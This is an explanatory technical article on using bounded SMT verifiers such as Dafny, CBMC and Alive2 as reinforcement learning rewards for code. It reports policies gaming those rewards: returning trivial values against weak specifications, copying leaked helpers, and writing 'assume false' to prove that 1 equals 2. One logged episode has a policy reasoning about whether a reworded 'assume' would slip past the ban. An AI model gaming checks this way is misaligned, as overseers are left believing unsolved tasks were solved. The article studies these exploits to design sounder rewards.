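# Using a Bounded SMT Verifier as a Reinforcement Learning Reward: How Its Errors and Timeouts Can Be Exploited

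## How a bounded SMT verifier becomes a reward, and the two ways it can be wrong

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may involve numbers, arrays, bit-vectors and similar objects. Software engineers use SMT solvers mostly inside verifiers, which check a program against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. More recently, researchers have used verifiers to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A language model writes a program, the verifier checks it, and training raises the probability of programs like the ones that passed.

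Unit tests, the usual source of reward for code, check only the inputs someone thought to include, whereas a verifier can check all inputs at once. *Re:Form* (2025), an early project of this kind, trained models on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and described the verifier's output as a "sound, fully automated evaluation signal". *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward to raise the share of held-out tasks with a verified solution from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs.

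Practical checks are inexact, though. Many cover only a few iterations of each loop, or only integers of one fixed width. Such a limit is the verifier's bound. Nearly all checks stop at a time limit, and some end without a verdict. Training makes the model, known in reinforcement learning as the policy, more likely to produce outputs that earn reward. If the check rewards some incorrect programs, the policy can learn to produce them. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

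### From a program to a query

Without running the program, a verifier translates it and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all hold if the program is correct. For a function that looks up a value in an array, one obligation might be that any index it returns lies between zero and the array's length. Others concern safety (no access outside the array) or termination.

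Each obligation has the form "whenever these premises hold, this conclusion holds". Solvers search for values that make a formula true, so the verifier turns the obligation around and has the solver look for a violation. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, write the two forms in essentially this way, with z for all the variables, P for the premises and Q for the conclusion:

```
obligation:   for every z,  P(z) implies Q(z)
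query:        is there a z with  P(z) and not Q(z)?
```

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists and the verdict is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", a violation exists, the verdict is refuted, and the values the solver found are a counterexample.

A solver can also return a third response. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that defines the common input language of SMT solvers, allows "unknown" when a search ends inconclusively, either because resources ran out or because the solver's methods are incomplete. A timeout is an unknown verdict caused by a time or resource limit. Incompleteness can produce an unknown verdict even when the solver has time left. According to Dafny's documentation, no algorithm can settle every statement about products of variables, so the solver falls back on heuristics and frequently fails to reach an answer. The search also depends on arbitrary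 choices, which the names and order of definitions in a file can influence, so a program that verifies today may time out after a trivial edit. Two programs with the same behaviour can therefore receive different rewards.

### One loop, three verdicts

Loops are where the approximation bites. The function below computes the integer square root of n, and Dafny's developers use a version of it to explain why correct code can fail to verify:

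```
root(n):
    r = 0
    while (r+1)*(r+1) <= n:
        r = r + 1
    return r
```

The specification requires the result r to satisfy r\*r ≤ n < (r+1)\*(r+1) for every whole number n ≥ 0, and the code is correct.

A formula has a fixed length and a loop does not, so a bounded verifier replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of the manual for CBMC, a bounded checker for C programs, describes the construction: each copy sits inside an "if", nested in the copy before it, so that the loop-free program matches the original on every run that stays within the bound. With two copies, `root` has three paths:

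| Iterations | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | n = 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 2 | n = 4 to 8 | 2 |
| 3 or more | n = 9 and above | absent from the formula |

The solver now checks whether any n on these three paths breaks the specification. None does, so it returns "unsatisfiable" and the verdict is "proved". The solver has shown only that `root` works for n from 0 to 8.

Changing `<=` to `<` in the loop condition makes the function return 0 on input 1, where the specification would then require 1 < 1. The solver returns "satisfiable" with n = 1, so the verdict is "refuted". Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the program on it, which makes refutations easier to audit than proofs.

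Raising the bound can change the verdict on an unchanged, correct program to unknown. Covering every 32-bit value of n takes 65,535 copies of the loop body, and the solver may reach its time limit on the larger formula. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for a widely used checker of compiler transformations: shallow unrolling misses bugs in later iterations, but deep unrolling makes the queries intractable.

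The last row of the table is the dangerous case for a reward. Suppose a policy writes `root` with one extra line after the loop, `if r > 2: r = 0`. The new function is wrong for every n from 9 upwards. But no path through two copies of the body makes r larger than 2, so the extra line has no effect inside the formula, and the solver still returns "unsatisfiable". *CBMC as debugging*, from the GitHub group model-checking, describes a C program whose loop never ends but which still gets the message "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" when CBMC unwinds the loop four times.

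Verifiers can remedy this by adding a check, called an unwinding assertion in CBMC, that the loop has finished by the last copy. For `root` with two copies, the assertion fails at n = 9, where the loop needs a third iteration. It therefore rejects both the faulty version with the extra line and the correct version.

Certora's *Loop Unrolling*, documentation for a verifier of blockchain programs, shows how the choice of mode determines the kind of error, using a function that counts up to n and returns the count. The tool's "optimistic" mode ignores runs beyond the bound, so it accepts the false claim that the function always returns less than 5. The default "pessimistic" mode reports such runs as violations, so it rejects the true claim that the function returns n, because the check fails for n above 2. Certora calls pessimistic mode sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim, and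 recommends care with optimistic mode, though it acknowledges that optimistic mode is useful in practice.

Integer width is also a bound, and it interacts with the number of iterations. In 8-bit arithmetic, where values wrap round to 0 after 255, `root` itself is faulty. For n of 225 or more, r reaches 15, the next comparison computes 16 × 16 = 256, which wraps to 0, and the loop continues when it should stop. A verifier that unrolls the loop into two copies of its body doesn't reach that comparison. A verifier that models integers as unbounded would miss the fault at any depth.

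The training runs of *Re:Form* and Ma and colleagues rely on deductive verifiers such as Dafny, which use loop invariants instead of unrolling loops. An invariant is a statement that holds before the loop and after every iteration, and the verifier reasons about the loop from that statement alone. Without an invariant, the solver can give r any value when the loop ends. The values n = 0 and r = 5 satisfy every premise and break the specification, even though no run of `root` produces them, so Dafny cannot verify the correct program. Adding the invariant r\*r ≤ n is enough. It holds at the start, each iteration preserves it, and together with the failed loop condition it implies the specification for every n.

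A deductive verifier therefore covers all iterations, but it rejects correct code that lacks the right annotations. When Dafny's developers stripped the annotations from 326 programs, 83 no longer verified. Such rejections are errors if the model was asked only for code, but not if it was also asked for a proof, since the proof is missing.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output and returns the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released language models, introduced the name. Earlier methods scored outputs with a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaced that network with a function that gives a fixed reward if the output is correct and nothing otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Tulu's simple checkers compared the final answer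 to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or tested whether a reply obeyed a stated constraint. An SMT verifier can replace these checkers.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the policy wrote eight Dafny programs for each task, and training made roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier. The reward included partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. The policy quickly learned to earn this credit, from a starting average of only 0.022 on validation tasks. The paper cautions that the rising reward curve measures optimisation of the verifier pipeline, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

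The usual training rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the policy produces a group of G outputs, and each output i receives a reward r_i. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training pushes the probability of that output up or down:

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G) ) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
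```

An output's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the group of outputs sampled for the same task, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive only if the output scores above the group's mean. Because of the division, rewards of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on how many outputs passed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case. If k of the G outputs pass, each passing output has advantage √((G−k)/k) and each failing output has −√(k/(G−k)). For groups of eight this gives:

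| Outputs that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly. A unanimous group provides no training signal because all its outputs receive the same reward, and such groups are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

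Unanimous failure is a particular problem for verified code, since a weak model may never produce a program and a complete proof together. Ma and colleagues therefore score each attempt by the weighted fraction of proof obligations it discharges, with a large bonus for full verification. Training with this graded reward reached 93.5% on DafnyBench, while an otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%.

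### Two directions of error

A reward can wrongly accept an output that violates the specification (an unsound acceptance) or wrongly reject one that meets it (a spurious rejection). The square-root example shows how each error affects a GRPO update. Suppose a group of eight programs contains one correct `root`, one copy of it with the extra line that makes it fail from n = 9 onward, and six programs that fail at n = 1.

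A perfect check would pass only the correct program, giving it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A two-copy check that ignores longer runs also passes the sabotaged program, so both get +1.73. Training then reinforces the sabotaged program as strongly as the correct one, and reinforces the correct one less than a perfect check would. The update can't distinguish the two because a binary reward gives a false positive and a genuine pass the same value, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes of test-based rewards. If the unwinding assertion is turned on and only full passes are rewarded, all eight programs fail, including the correct one, and the group provides no training signal.

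The effect is worse on hard tasks. If the policy produces no correct program, a single unsound acceptance creates a difference in reward where there would have been none, and the whole update for that task pushes the policy towards the faulty program. A spurious rejection does comparable damage on easy tasks. If all eight programs are correct but the verifier rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65.

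The names for these errors are confusing because two research communities use "false negative" in opposite senses. Developers of bug-finders count a reported bug as a positive, so their false negative is a missed bug, while reward researchers count a correct answer as a positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR, follows the reward convention and defines the false-negative rate as the probability that the verifier rejects a response that deserved reward.

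| Event | To a bug-finder | To a judge of correctness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound acceptance | false negative | false positive | Demand more evidence before paying |
| Spurious rejection | false positive | false negative | Give correct programs more ways, or more time, to pass |

An engineer who reads that a verifier "has many false negatives" and mistakes which kind of error is meant will make the reward worse. If the verifier misses bugs, the engineer should add unwinding assertions or reward only proofs. If it rejects correct programs, those changes will make it reject more of them, and the likely fixes are a longer time limit or help with annotations.

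### Three sources of wrong reward

The direction of an error does not reveal its cause, and the causes need different repairs.

Sometimes the verdict itself is false, because the solver reports "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution or because the translation into logic loses part of the program. Diffblue's *CProver manual* warns of an option that removes code judged irrelevant before the check. Users have reported that it can discard the body of a function that assigns a value, which produces counterexamples that do not exist in the real program and flips the result. The manual treats any such behaviour under default settings as an extremely serious bug. A policy could still find such a flaw, because training may put far more unusual programs through a verifier than its developers tried.

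Probably more often, the verdict is true but the scoring rule misuses it. The verdict "no violation within two iterations" was true of the sabotaged square root, but the scoring rule rewarded it as though it meant "correct". Treating a failed unwinding assertion as proof of a bug is the reverse mistake, since the failure shows only that the bound was too small.

Timeouts can cause both kinds of error. Cao and colleagues, who use solvers to check mathematical certificates that a control system stays safe, report an obligation on which the solver reached its 30-second limit. The obligation was true, as a language model then proved on its third attempt in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. A reward rule that counts timeouts as failures would have spuriously rejected that obligation. If the rule counts them as passes instead, it unsoundly accepts any wrong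 program that times out, even if the solver has never returned a false answer.

Finally, the verdict can be correct for a specification that doesn't capture what people wanted. If the square-root specification is cut to only its first half, r\*r ≤ n, a function that always returns 0 is provably correct for every input. OpenJML's *JML Tutorial*, a guide to a verifier for Java, notes that code and specification can agree and both be wrong about what people wanted. This is not unsound acceptance as defined above, because the output meets its specification. Gupta and Joshi measure errors against the reward the designer intended, so they would count it as a false positive. Two teams can therefore correctly report different error rates for the same verifier because they define errors differently.

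When a program is wrongly rewarded, the cause can usually be found by hand, starting from an input on which the program misbehaves. If the specification allows that behaviour, the specification is at fault, and a better solver will not help. If the specification forbids it, the input was within what the verifier checked, and the solver returned "unsatisfiable", then the solver or the translation produced a false result. Otherwise, the scoring rule rewarded something that the verifier never established. The sabotaged square root, for example, misbehaves at n = 9. The specification forbids a result of 0 there, but the formula covered inputs only up to n = 8, so the fault lies in the scoring rule.

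## Fixing the specification and the rules of proof

A policy can also earn a correct "proved" verdict without doing the task. The cause is then in the specification or in the rules for what counts as a proof, so a designer has to settle both before training starts.

The square-root function illustrates four ways this happens. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions (`requires`), which the caller must guarantee, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the result must satisfy.

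| Fault | A submission for `root` that Dafny would prove |
|---|---|
| Weak specification | The postcondition asks only for r\*r ≤ n, and the program returns 0 |
| Leaked solution | The specification defines a function that computes the root, and the program calls it |
| Altered specification | The policy adds the precondition n = 0, and the program returns 0 |
| Assumption in place of proof | The program returns 0, after a statement that tells the verifier to assume the result is correct |

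Weak specifications and leaked solutions are faults in the task that exist before training begins. The policy introduces alterations and assumptions during training, so checking each submission can catch them.

### A training run on weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Max Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Each prompt gave the problem in English, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the policy to fill in. Another 265 problems served for validation. The reward had three levels:

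```
1.0   compiles, verifies and passes the anti-cheating check
0.1   compiles and passes the anti-cheating check, but does not verify
0     anything else
```

The anti-cheating check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring whitespace. It also looked for explicit ways to switch off the verifier, such as `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. The run therefore had some protection against altered specifications and blatant assumptions, but none against faults in the original specifications.

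Average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500 while the reward on training problems climbed to 0.752. The thesis's abstract presents the rise as one from 2.2% to 58.1%, which reads like a pass rate, but the average includes the 0.1 given to programs that only compiled. At the peak, 53.4% of programs verified if every failing program compiled, and 58.1% if none did, so partial credit can account for at most about five points. At the start it could account for the whole average, since a policy with 22% of its programs compiling and none verifying would also score 0.022. Tan saw outputs drift towards templates that compile, and when nothing in the group verifies, partial credit this small can change a policy as much as full credit.

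The larger doubt is about the programs that did verify. Tan examined the outputs for five validation problems, logged at every checkpoint. The code that the policy added soon shrank to very little and then barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, a single line of code earned the full reward:

```
postcondition in the task:   result >= 0
code the policy wrote:       result := 0;
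```

The specification requires only that the result not be negative. Returning zero satisfies this for every input, so the proof is valid even though the program does nothing to solve the packing problem.

The second logged example concerns the area of a farm:

```
helper in the prompt:    RemainingFarmArea(a, b) = a*b - a - b + 1
main postcondition:      result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
code the policy wrote:   result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
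```

Here the helper function already computes the answer, and the policy calls it. Unlike the cowbell program, this one returns the area that the specification defines, so it would satisfy someone who only wanted that number. But rewarding it reinforces copying from the prompt. Dafny lets an author mark a helper as "ghost", which makes it available to proofs but not to running code. That would block the call, though the policy could still copy the one-line formula. It is easier to avoid leaking the answer when a result is simpler to describe than to compute. For example, a specification for sorting can require the same elements in ascending order without containing a sorting algorithm.

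Five problems out of 265 are enough to show that the policy exploited bad specifications, but not how much of the 0.581 came from doing so. Tan did not estimate that share.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan responded by cleaning the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how hard the task was. Keeping only the faithful, nontrivial tasks with little leakage left 1,149. Losses were heaviest in APPS, the collection of programming problems used in the first run, where 196 of 677 tasks remained. In DafnyBench, 294 of 443 remained.

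Training the 7B model on the filtered tasks went much worse than the first run. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. This is roughly what one would expect if the first run's reward had come largely from exploiting weak specifications. However, the filter also removed easy problems, the new tasks came from eight collections instead of one, and the output format changed, so the difference between the runs does not measure how much gaming occurred in the first.

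The final reward of 0.097 does not establish a 9.7% pass rate, because a policy would earn the same reward if 97% of its programs compiled and none verified. The abstract nonetheless presents it as a pass rate and reports an improvement to 31.1% from a later run. That run used a different, larger model with 30 billion parameters and allowed four attempts per problem, showing the model the verifier's error messages between attempts. Before any training, the larger model solved 5.4% of the problems under those conditions, which is a better baseline for the 31.1%.

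Filtering made the reward more trustworthy but sparser. Tan concludes that the choice of tasks is part of the reward function, and the two logged examples support this. The reward code was identical for every problem, but whether it rewarded real work depended on the specification it was checking.

### When the policy writes the specification

Some projects have the policy write the specification. In *Re:Form*, the model received finished code and had to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. When it was rewarded for output that compiled and verified, the share of outputs that verified rose during training, but the share with a specification at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The policy left out clauses it could not prove and added ones that are true of any program, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` or a claim followed by `|| true`.

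The project then added a reward for specifications that match or exceed the reference, which Dafny can check as two implications:

```
reference precondition  implies  generated precondition
reference precondition  implies  (generated postcondition implies reference postcondition)
```

The first implication stops the policy from excluding awkward inputs, and the second stops it from weakening what the specification guarantees about the result. Requiring both lowered the verification rate slightly but halted the decline in quality. This reward nearly eliminated trivial specifications. Among 115 failures sampled from a 3B model trained this way, only 4 specifications were trivial, while 60 were too weak and 51 could not be verified.

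A reward based on comparison with a reference specification stops increasing once the policy's specification beats the reference, which may itself be poor. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification said only that if the method returns true, the name is in the list, so a method that always returns false satisfies it. A policy trained against this reference added that the method must return true if the name is first in the list. It received full reward, although its specification still allowed the method to return false when the name appeared only later in the list.

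They instead test specifications with wrong answers. They run the given code on concrete inputs, record the outputs, replace each output with a false one, and count how many of the false pairs a specification rejects. Their running example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element. A stronger one also allows an empty array and adds the guarantee that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements.

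| Input | True output | False output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Both specifications verify, but the weak one rejects a quarter of the false outputs and the stronger one rejects three quarters. *SpecRL* gives a reward of 0.05 for output that contains a Dafny program, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of false outputs the specification rejects. The total reward is zero if the submission contains an assumption, changes the code, or includes a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without the rule on vacuous clauses, an empty specification that verifies would receive 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious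 attempt that compiles but fails to verify.

Huang and colleagues tested two parts of this reward by removing each in turn, using a 1.5B model and a set of programs not used in training:

| Training | False outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 22.24% |
| Without the false-output tests | 19.11% |
| Without the reward for verifying | 29.42% |

The model trained without a reward for verifying scored highest on the false-output tests but was the least useful. Fewer than 1.72% of its specifications verified, compared with 1.72% for the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and 4.42% for the model trained with the full reward. A specification that rejects every output, including the correct one, gets a perfect score on false-output tests, so the tests are meaningful only for specifications that the verifier has accepted. Huang and colleagues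 did not run a version without the zero reward for vacuous clauses, so how much that rule contributes is unknown.

A designer who supplies the specifications could also use false outputs to test them. Given one correct program per task, the designer can alter its outputs and discard tasks whose specification accepts the altered ones. The cowbell specification would fail at once because it would accept every non-negative wrong answer. The cost is modest, since Huang and colleagues built 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs with about $250 of language model calls.

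The method suits problems with one right answer per input, because in other problems an altered output may also be right. A computer must also be able to evaluate the specification on a concrete case, which ruled out 17% of the otherwise suitable programs in the project's largest collection. Because the tests compare the specification with a program, if the program solves the wrong problem, a specification with the same error gets full marks. The tests also cannot detect a specification that leaks the answer, such as the farm specification, which rejects every wrong answer because it contains the right one.

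### Counting what the policy has to prove

A good specification is of little use if the policy can change it. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on restoring missing annotations. It counted a program as solved only if it verified, kept all its preconditions and postconditions, and did not use `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. Ma and colleagues turned similar rules into a training reward that penalized violations and gave partial credit for incomplete proofs.

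Their policy works on each task for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read the error messages and submit more than once, and its best submission counts. In annotation repair, the policy gets correct code and must supply the missing invariants and other proof steps. In code generation, it gets only the specification and must write both the code and the proof.

Partial credit depends on the proof obligations, which the environment sorts into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety, loop invariants and termination. For each category c, let N_c be the number of obligations that the task requires and e_c the number that fail in the submission. Then:

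```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = weighted average of r_c over the categories with N_c > 0
```

In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1.0, postconditions 0.5, and the rest 0.25. A program that doesn't compile gets Ω = 0.

The environment fixes N_c before the policy writes anything. If it instead counted the obligations in the submission, a policy could add twenty trivial invariants (just `true`) and prove them all, making one failed postcondition a small fraction of the total. With fixed counts, such invariants add nothing to the reward.

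Annotation repair needs a further check, because a specification doesn't state the intermediate facts a proof has to establish. Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof and keep them hidden from the policy. The environment inserts each fact into the submission at the corresponding point as an assertion, called a probe, to test whether the policy's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

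A probe is easier to pass if the environment inserts it as another loop invariant. A verifier may assume every invariant of a loop while checking that an iteration preserves them, so the probe can be used in its own proof. When Ma and colleagues inserted probes this way, submissions with only empty invariants passed most of them. Inserting the probes as separate assertions cut those submissions' pass rate to about a third of its earlier level. Probes that hold without any annotations are also worthless, and removing them eliminated about two thirds of the candidates on DafnyBench. This left most tasks with no probes, so probes mainly add detail to the reward on harder tasks.

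In one logged repair task, the code decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, and the policy's four submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 3.0. The first three scores fit the formula if the task has one postcondition and two invariant obligations, which would be its two probes. On the first attempt the postcondition and one invariant failed, giving (1.0 × ½ + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.33. On the second only the postcondition failed, giving 0.67. The third met every counted obligation but contained an extra assertion that Dafny could not prove. Only the fourth verified, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three the same score.

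### Ranking honest failure above cheating

Before scoring a submission, the environment audits it in two ways. The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The proof check searches for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proving it. The score is then Ω, minus 1 if the specification has changed, minus 3 if the proof check fails, plus 2 if the program verifies and passes both checks. This gives the following order:

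| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with specification and proof intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumption or similar construct in place of a proof | −2 or lower |

The penalty for submitting nothing exists because most early attempts score close to zero, so without it a policy might learn not to try. Ma and colleagues say that submitting nothing ranks above every dishonest submission, but by their own numbers it ranks below submitting an altered specification. Under GRPO, an episode that alters the specification could therefore still receive a positive advantage if most episodes in its group submit nothing.

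The graded reward did much better than a pass-or-fail reward in code generation, but only slightly better in annotation repair. In DafnyBench code generation, the reported scores were 93.5% and 71.0%, a difference of 28 programs out of 124. In annotation repair, they were 76.7% and 75.2%, a difference of two programs out of 129. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same held-out programs, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to groups in which every episode fails, where only the graded reward can still rank the episodes.

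The comparison doesn't measure the value of the audit, because the pass-or-fail run also rewarded only sound proofs. No run without the audit is available, so the evidence of how much cheating it prevented is indirect. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size, and the rate fell to near zero for the largest model. Some of those failures were probably careless edits rather than attempts to cheat. In one repair episode, the policy rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, which the task did not allow, and the audit rejected the submission.

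The audit also cannot repair a bad specification. The cowbell program would pass both checks, since the policy did not change the specification or add assumptions. Of the DafnyBench tasks it examined, Tan's filter rejected a third as unfaithful, leaky or too easy, so part of the 93.5% may come from such tasks.

A specification can also describe something other than the code people will run. Ma and colleagues trained on a second benchmark, SWE-Proof, in which the policy proves a small model of how a Python project should behave after a reported bug is fixed. When they also asked the policy to fix the project, 88.1% of held-out episodes ended with a verified model, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests.

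### A proof that 1 equals 2

Two episodes that Ma and colleagues logged show what a verifier alone would have rewarded. In the first, the policy had to add invariants to a method that removes odd numbers from an array, and it once submitted an essentially empty file. Dafny reported success because the file contained nothing to prove. The specification check found every required clause missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On its next turn, the policy restored the program, added the right invariants and received 3.0.

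The task in the second episode came from a course exercise, and nobody could have completed it honestly by writing code for every method, because two of the methods have impossible postconditions. The first, `q`, takes whole numbers x and y, with y greater than x + 2, and its postcondition requires a perfect square strictly between them. The policy worked out in its reasoning that none exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The second, `strange`, takes no input, and its postcondition is that 1 equals 2.

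The policy wrote `assume false` as the body of `q`, and had `strange` call `q` with 4 and 8.

Dafny verified the program. The statement `assume false` adds a premise that no values satisfy, so the solver cannot find a violation of any conclusion. Verifiers check a caller against the specification of the method it calls and ignore that method's body. The method called in `strange` is specified to return a number whose square is between 4 and 8, which is impossible here, so Dafny can prove anything after the call, including 1 = 2.

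The verifier had accepted every counted obligation, so Ω was 1.0, and a reward based on the verifier's result alone would have been the maximum of 3.0. The audit found the assumption and also that the policy had removed another method from the file. The score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

On the next turn, the policy produced 559 lines of reasoning. These included the possibility that the ban covered only the exact phrase `assume false`, so that `assume` followed by the desired postcondition might be allowed. The response reached its length limit before the policy submitted anything.

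There may also have been an exploit that looked honest. The exercise left `q` without a body, and Dafny assumes the specification of such a method without proof, which was apparently what students were meant to learn. The audit permits whatever the task's author wrote, so a submission that left `q` unchanged and called it from `strange` would probably have passed both checks and still proved that 1 equals 2. Only a review of the tasks before training would remove a case like this.

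### Why the two checks differ in strength

The specification check compares each submission's signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations with the originals held by the environment. Any difference counts as a failure, so nobody has to foresee how a policy might tamper with them. Ma and colleagues compare the parsed clauses instead of the raw text, so new comments, different spacing or harmless reordering don't cause a rejection. The check covers only the items on its list, which has to include termination measures because a method that never returns can satisfy any postcondition.

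No such original exists for the proof. The policy is meant to write something new there, and many different proofs are acceptable. The proof check therefore works from a list of forbidden constructs, which Ma and colleagues group into three families:

- assumptions that the verifier does not check;
- axioms and lemmas stated without a proof, including declarations with a body outside the verified code;
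- attributes and directives that exclude part of a program from verification.

A construct missing from the list gets through. The policy was looking for such a gap when it reasoned about a differently worded `assume`. The list in this case covers unchecked assumptions in general and would presumably have caught the second wording, but a filter that only searches for the text `assume false` would have missed it. The list is also specific to one language. Dafny, Verus and Nagini each have their own ways to admit a statement without proof, and a new release can add another, so anyone who changes or upgrades the verifier has to review the list again.

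A designer could make the proof check a positive test too, by listing the constructs a proof may contain and rejecting everything else. This would block unforeseen loopholes by default, but it would also reject valid proofs that use an unlisted construct. Tan's later runs moved partly in this direction. Instead of a whole file, the policy returned separate pieces of code, which the environment inserted into the editable parts of a fixed template. This makes the specification much harder to alter, but a proof check is still needed because the policy can place an assumption inside one of the pieces.

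## Choosing the bound and deciding when to trust a proof

Even with a good specification and no hidden assumptions, a "proved" verdict can cover less than it seems to, because of the bound or because the verifier doesn't model part of the programming language. A bug in the translation or the solver can also make the verdict false.

Alive2 is a good example because its developers describe its limits in detail. It checks the optimisations of LLVM, the framework behind many C, C++ and Rust compilers, and researchers have also used it as a training reward. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alive2* that the tool compares a function before and after an optimisation and checks that, for every input, the new function does only what the old one allowed. The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one.

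Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 to find compiler bugs without false alarms, and where exact checking took too much computation, they mostly chose to miss bugs. That suits compiler developers, who used it to report and fix dozens of bugs. When the verifier supplies a reward, however, every missed bug is an unsound acceptance. The word "soundness" can also mislead. The *Alive2* paper says its design errs "on the side of soundness", meaning that the bugs it reports are real, whereas Certora calls a mode sound if it never certifies a false claim.

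### A fault just past the bound

Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, give an example of an edit that Alive2 wrongly approves. The original code multiplies two arrays element by element and adds the products to a third. The edit inserts one condition:

```
for (nl = 0; nl < iterations; nl++)
    for (i = 0; i < LEN; i++)
        if (i < 2)                    <- inserted
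            a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

Suppose the outer loop runs once, `a` starts as all zeros, and `b` and `c` contain only ones:

| LEN | `a` after the original | `a` after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] | [1] |
| 2 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 3 | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] |

With a bound of 2, Alive2 checks the first two rows for all possible array contents and finds no difference. Checking the third row requires a bound of 3. Training that also rewards speed would especially favor an edit like this, because the edited program skips almost all the work on long arrays.

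Alive2 leaves out the longer runs without warning. It redirects any jump past the last copy of the loop body to a special block, then assumes that no run reaches that block. Jelvani and colleagues call these constraints assertions, but CBMC's unwinding assertions have the opposite effect, since they report a long run instead of dropping it from the check.

The right bound depends on what the policy may change. Lopes and colleagues recommend a bound of at least 2 for optimisations that don't change loops, so that the check covers values carried from one iteration to the next. Vectorisation, which replaces many iterations with one operation on a block of data, may need a bound of 64. If one vectorised iteration does the work of 32 ordinary ones, the original loop needs 64 copies to match two vectorised iterations. With a bound of 16, the check would exclude every run long enough to enter the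 vectorised code, so it would accept anything the policy wrote there.

### Larger bounds and random bounds

A large bound takes a lot of computation when loops are nested, because the copies multiply. Three nested loops with a bound of 15 each need 3,375 copies of the innermost body. Jelvani and colleagues therefore modified Alive2 to accept a separate bound for each loop. In the array example, a bound of 1 for the outer loop and 3 for the inner one exposes the fault with three copies of the body instead of nine.

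Their search tries combinations of bounds in random order. If Alive2 proves one combination, the proof also covers every combination with equal or smaller bounds, so the search skips those. If Alive2 times out, the search skips all larger combinations. The search ends if Alive2 finds a counterexample. For one function with three nested loops, the highest single bound that Alive2 could check for all loops without timing out was 10. With separate bounds, it could check 15, 15 and 6, and also 15, 2 and 15.

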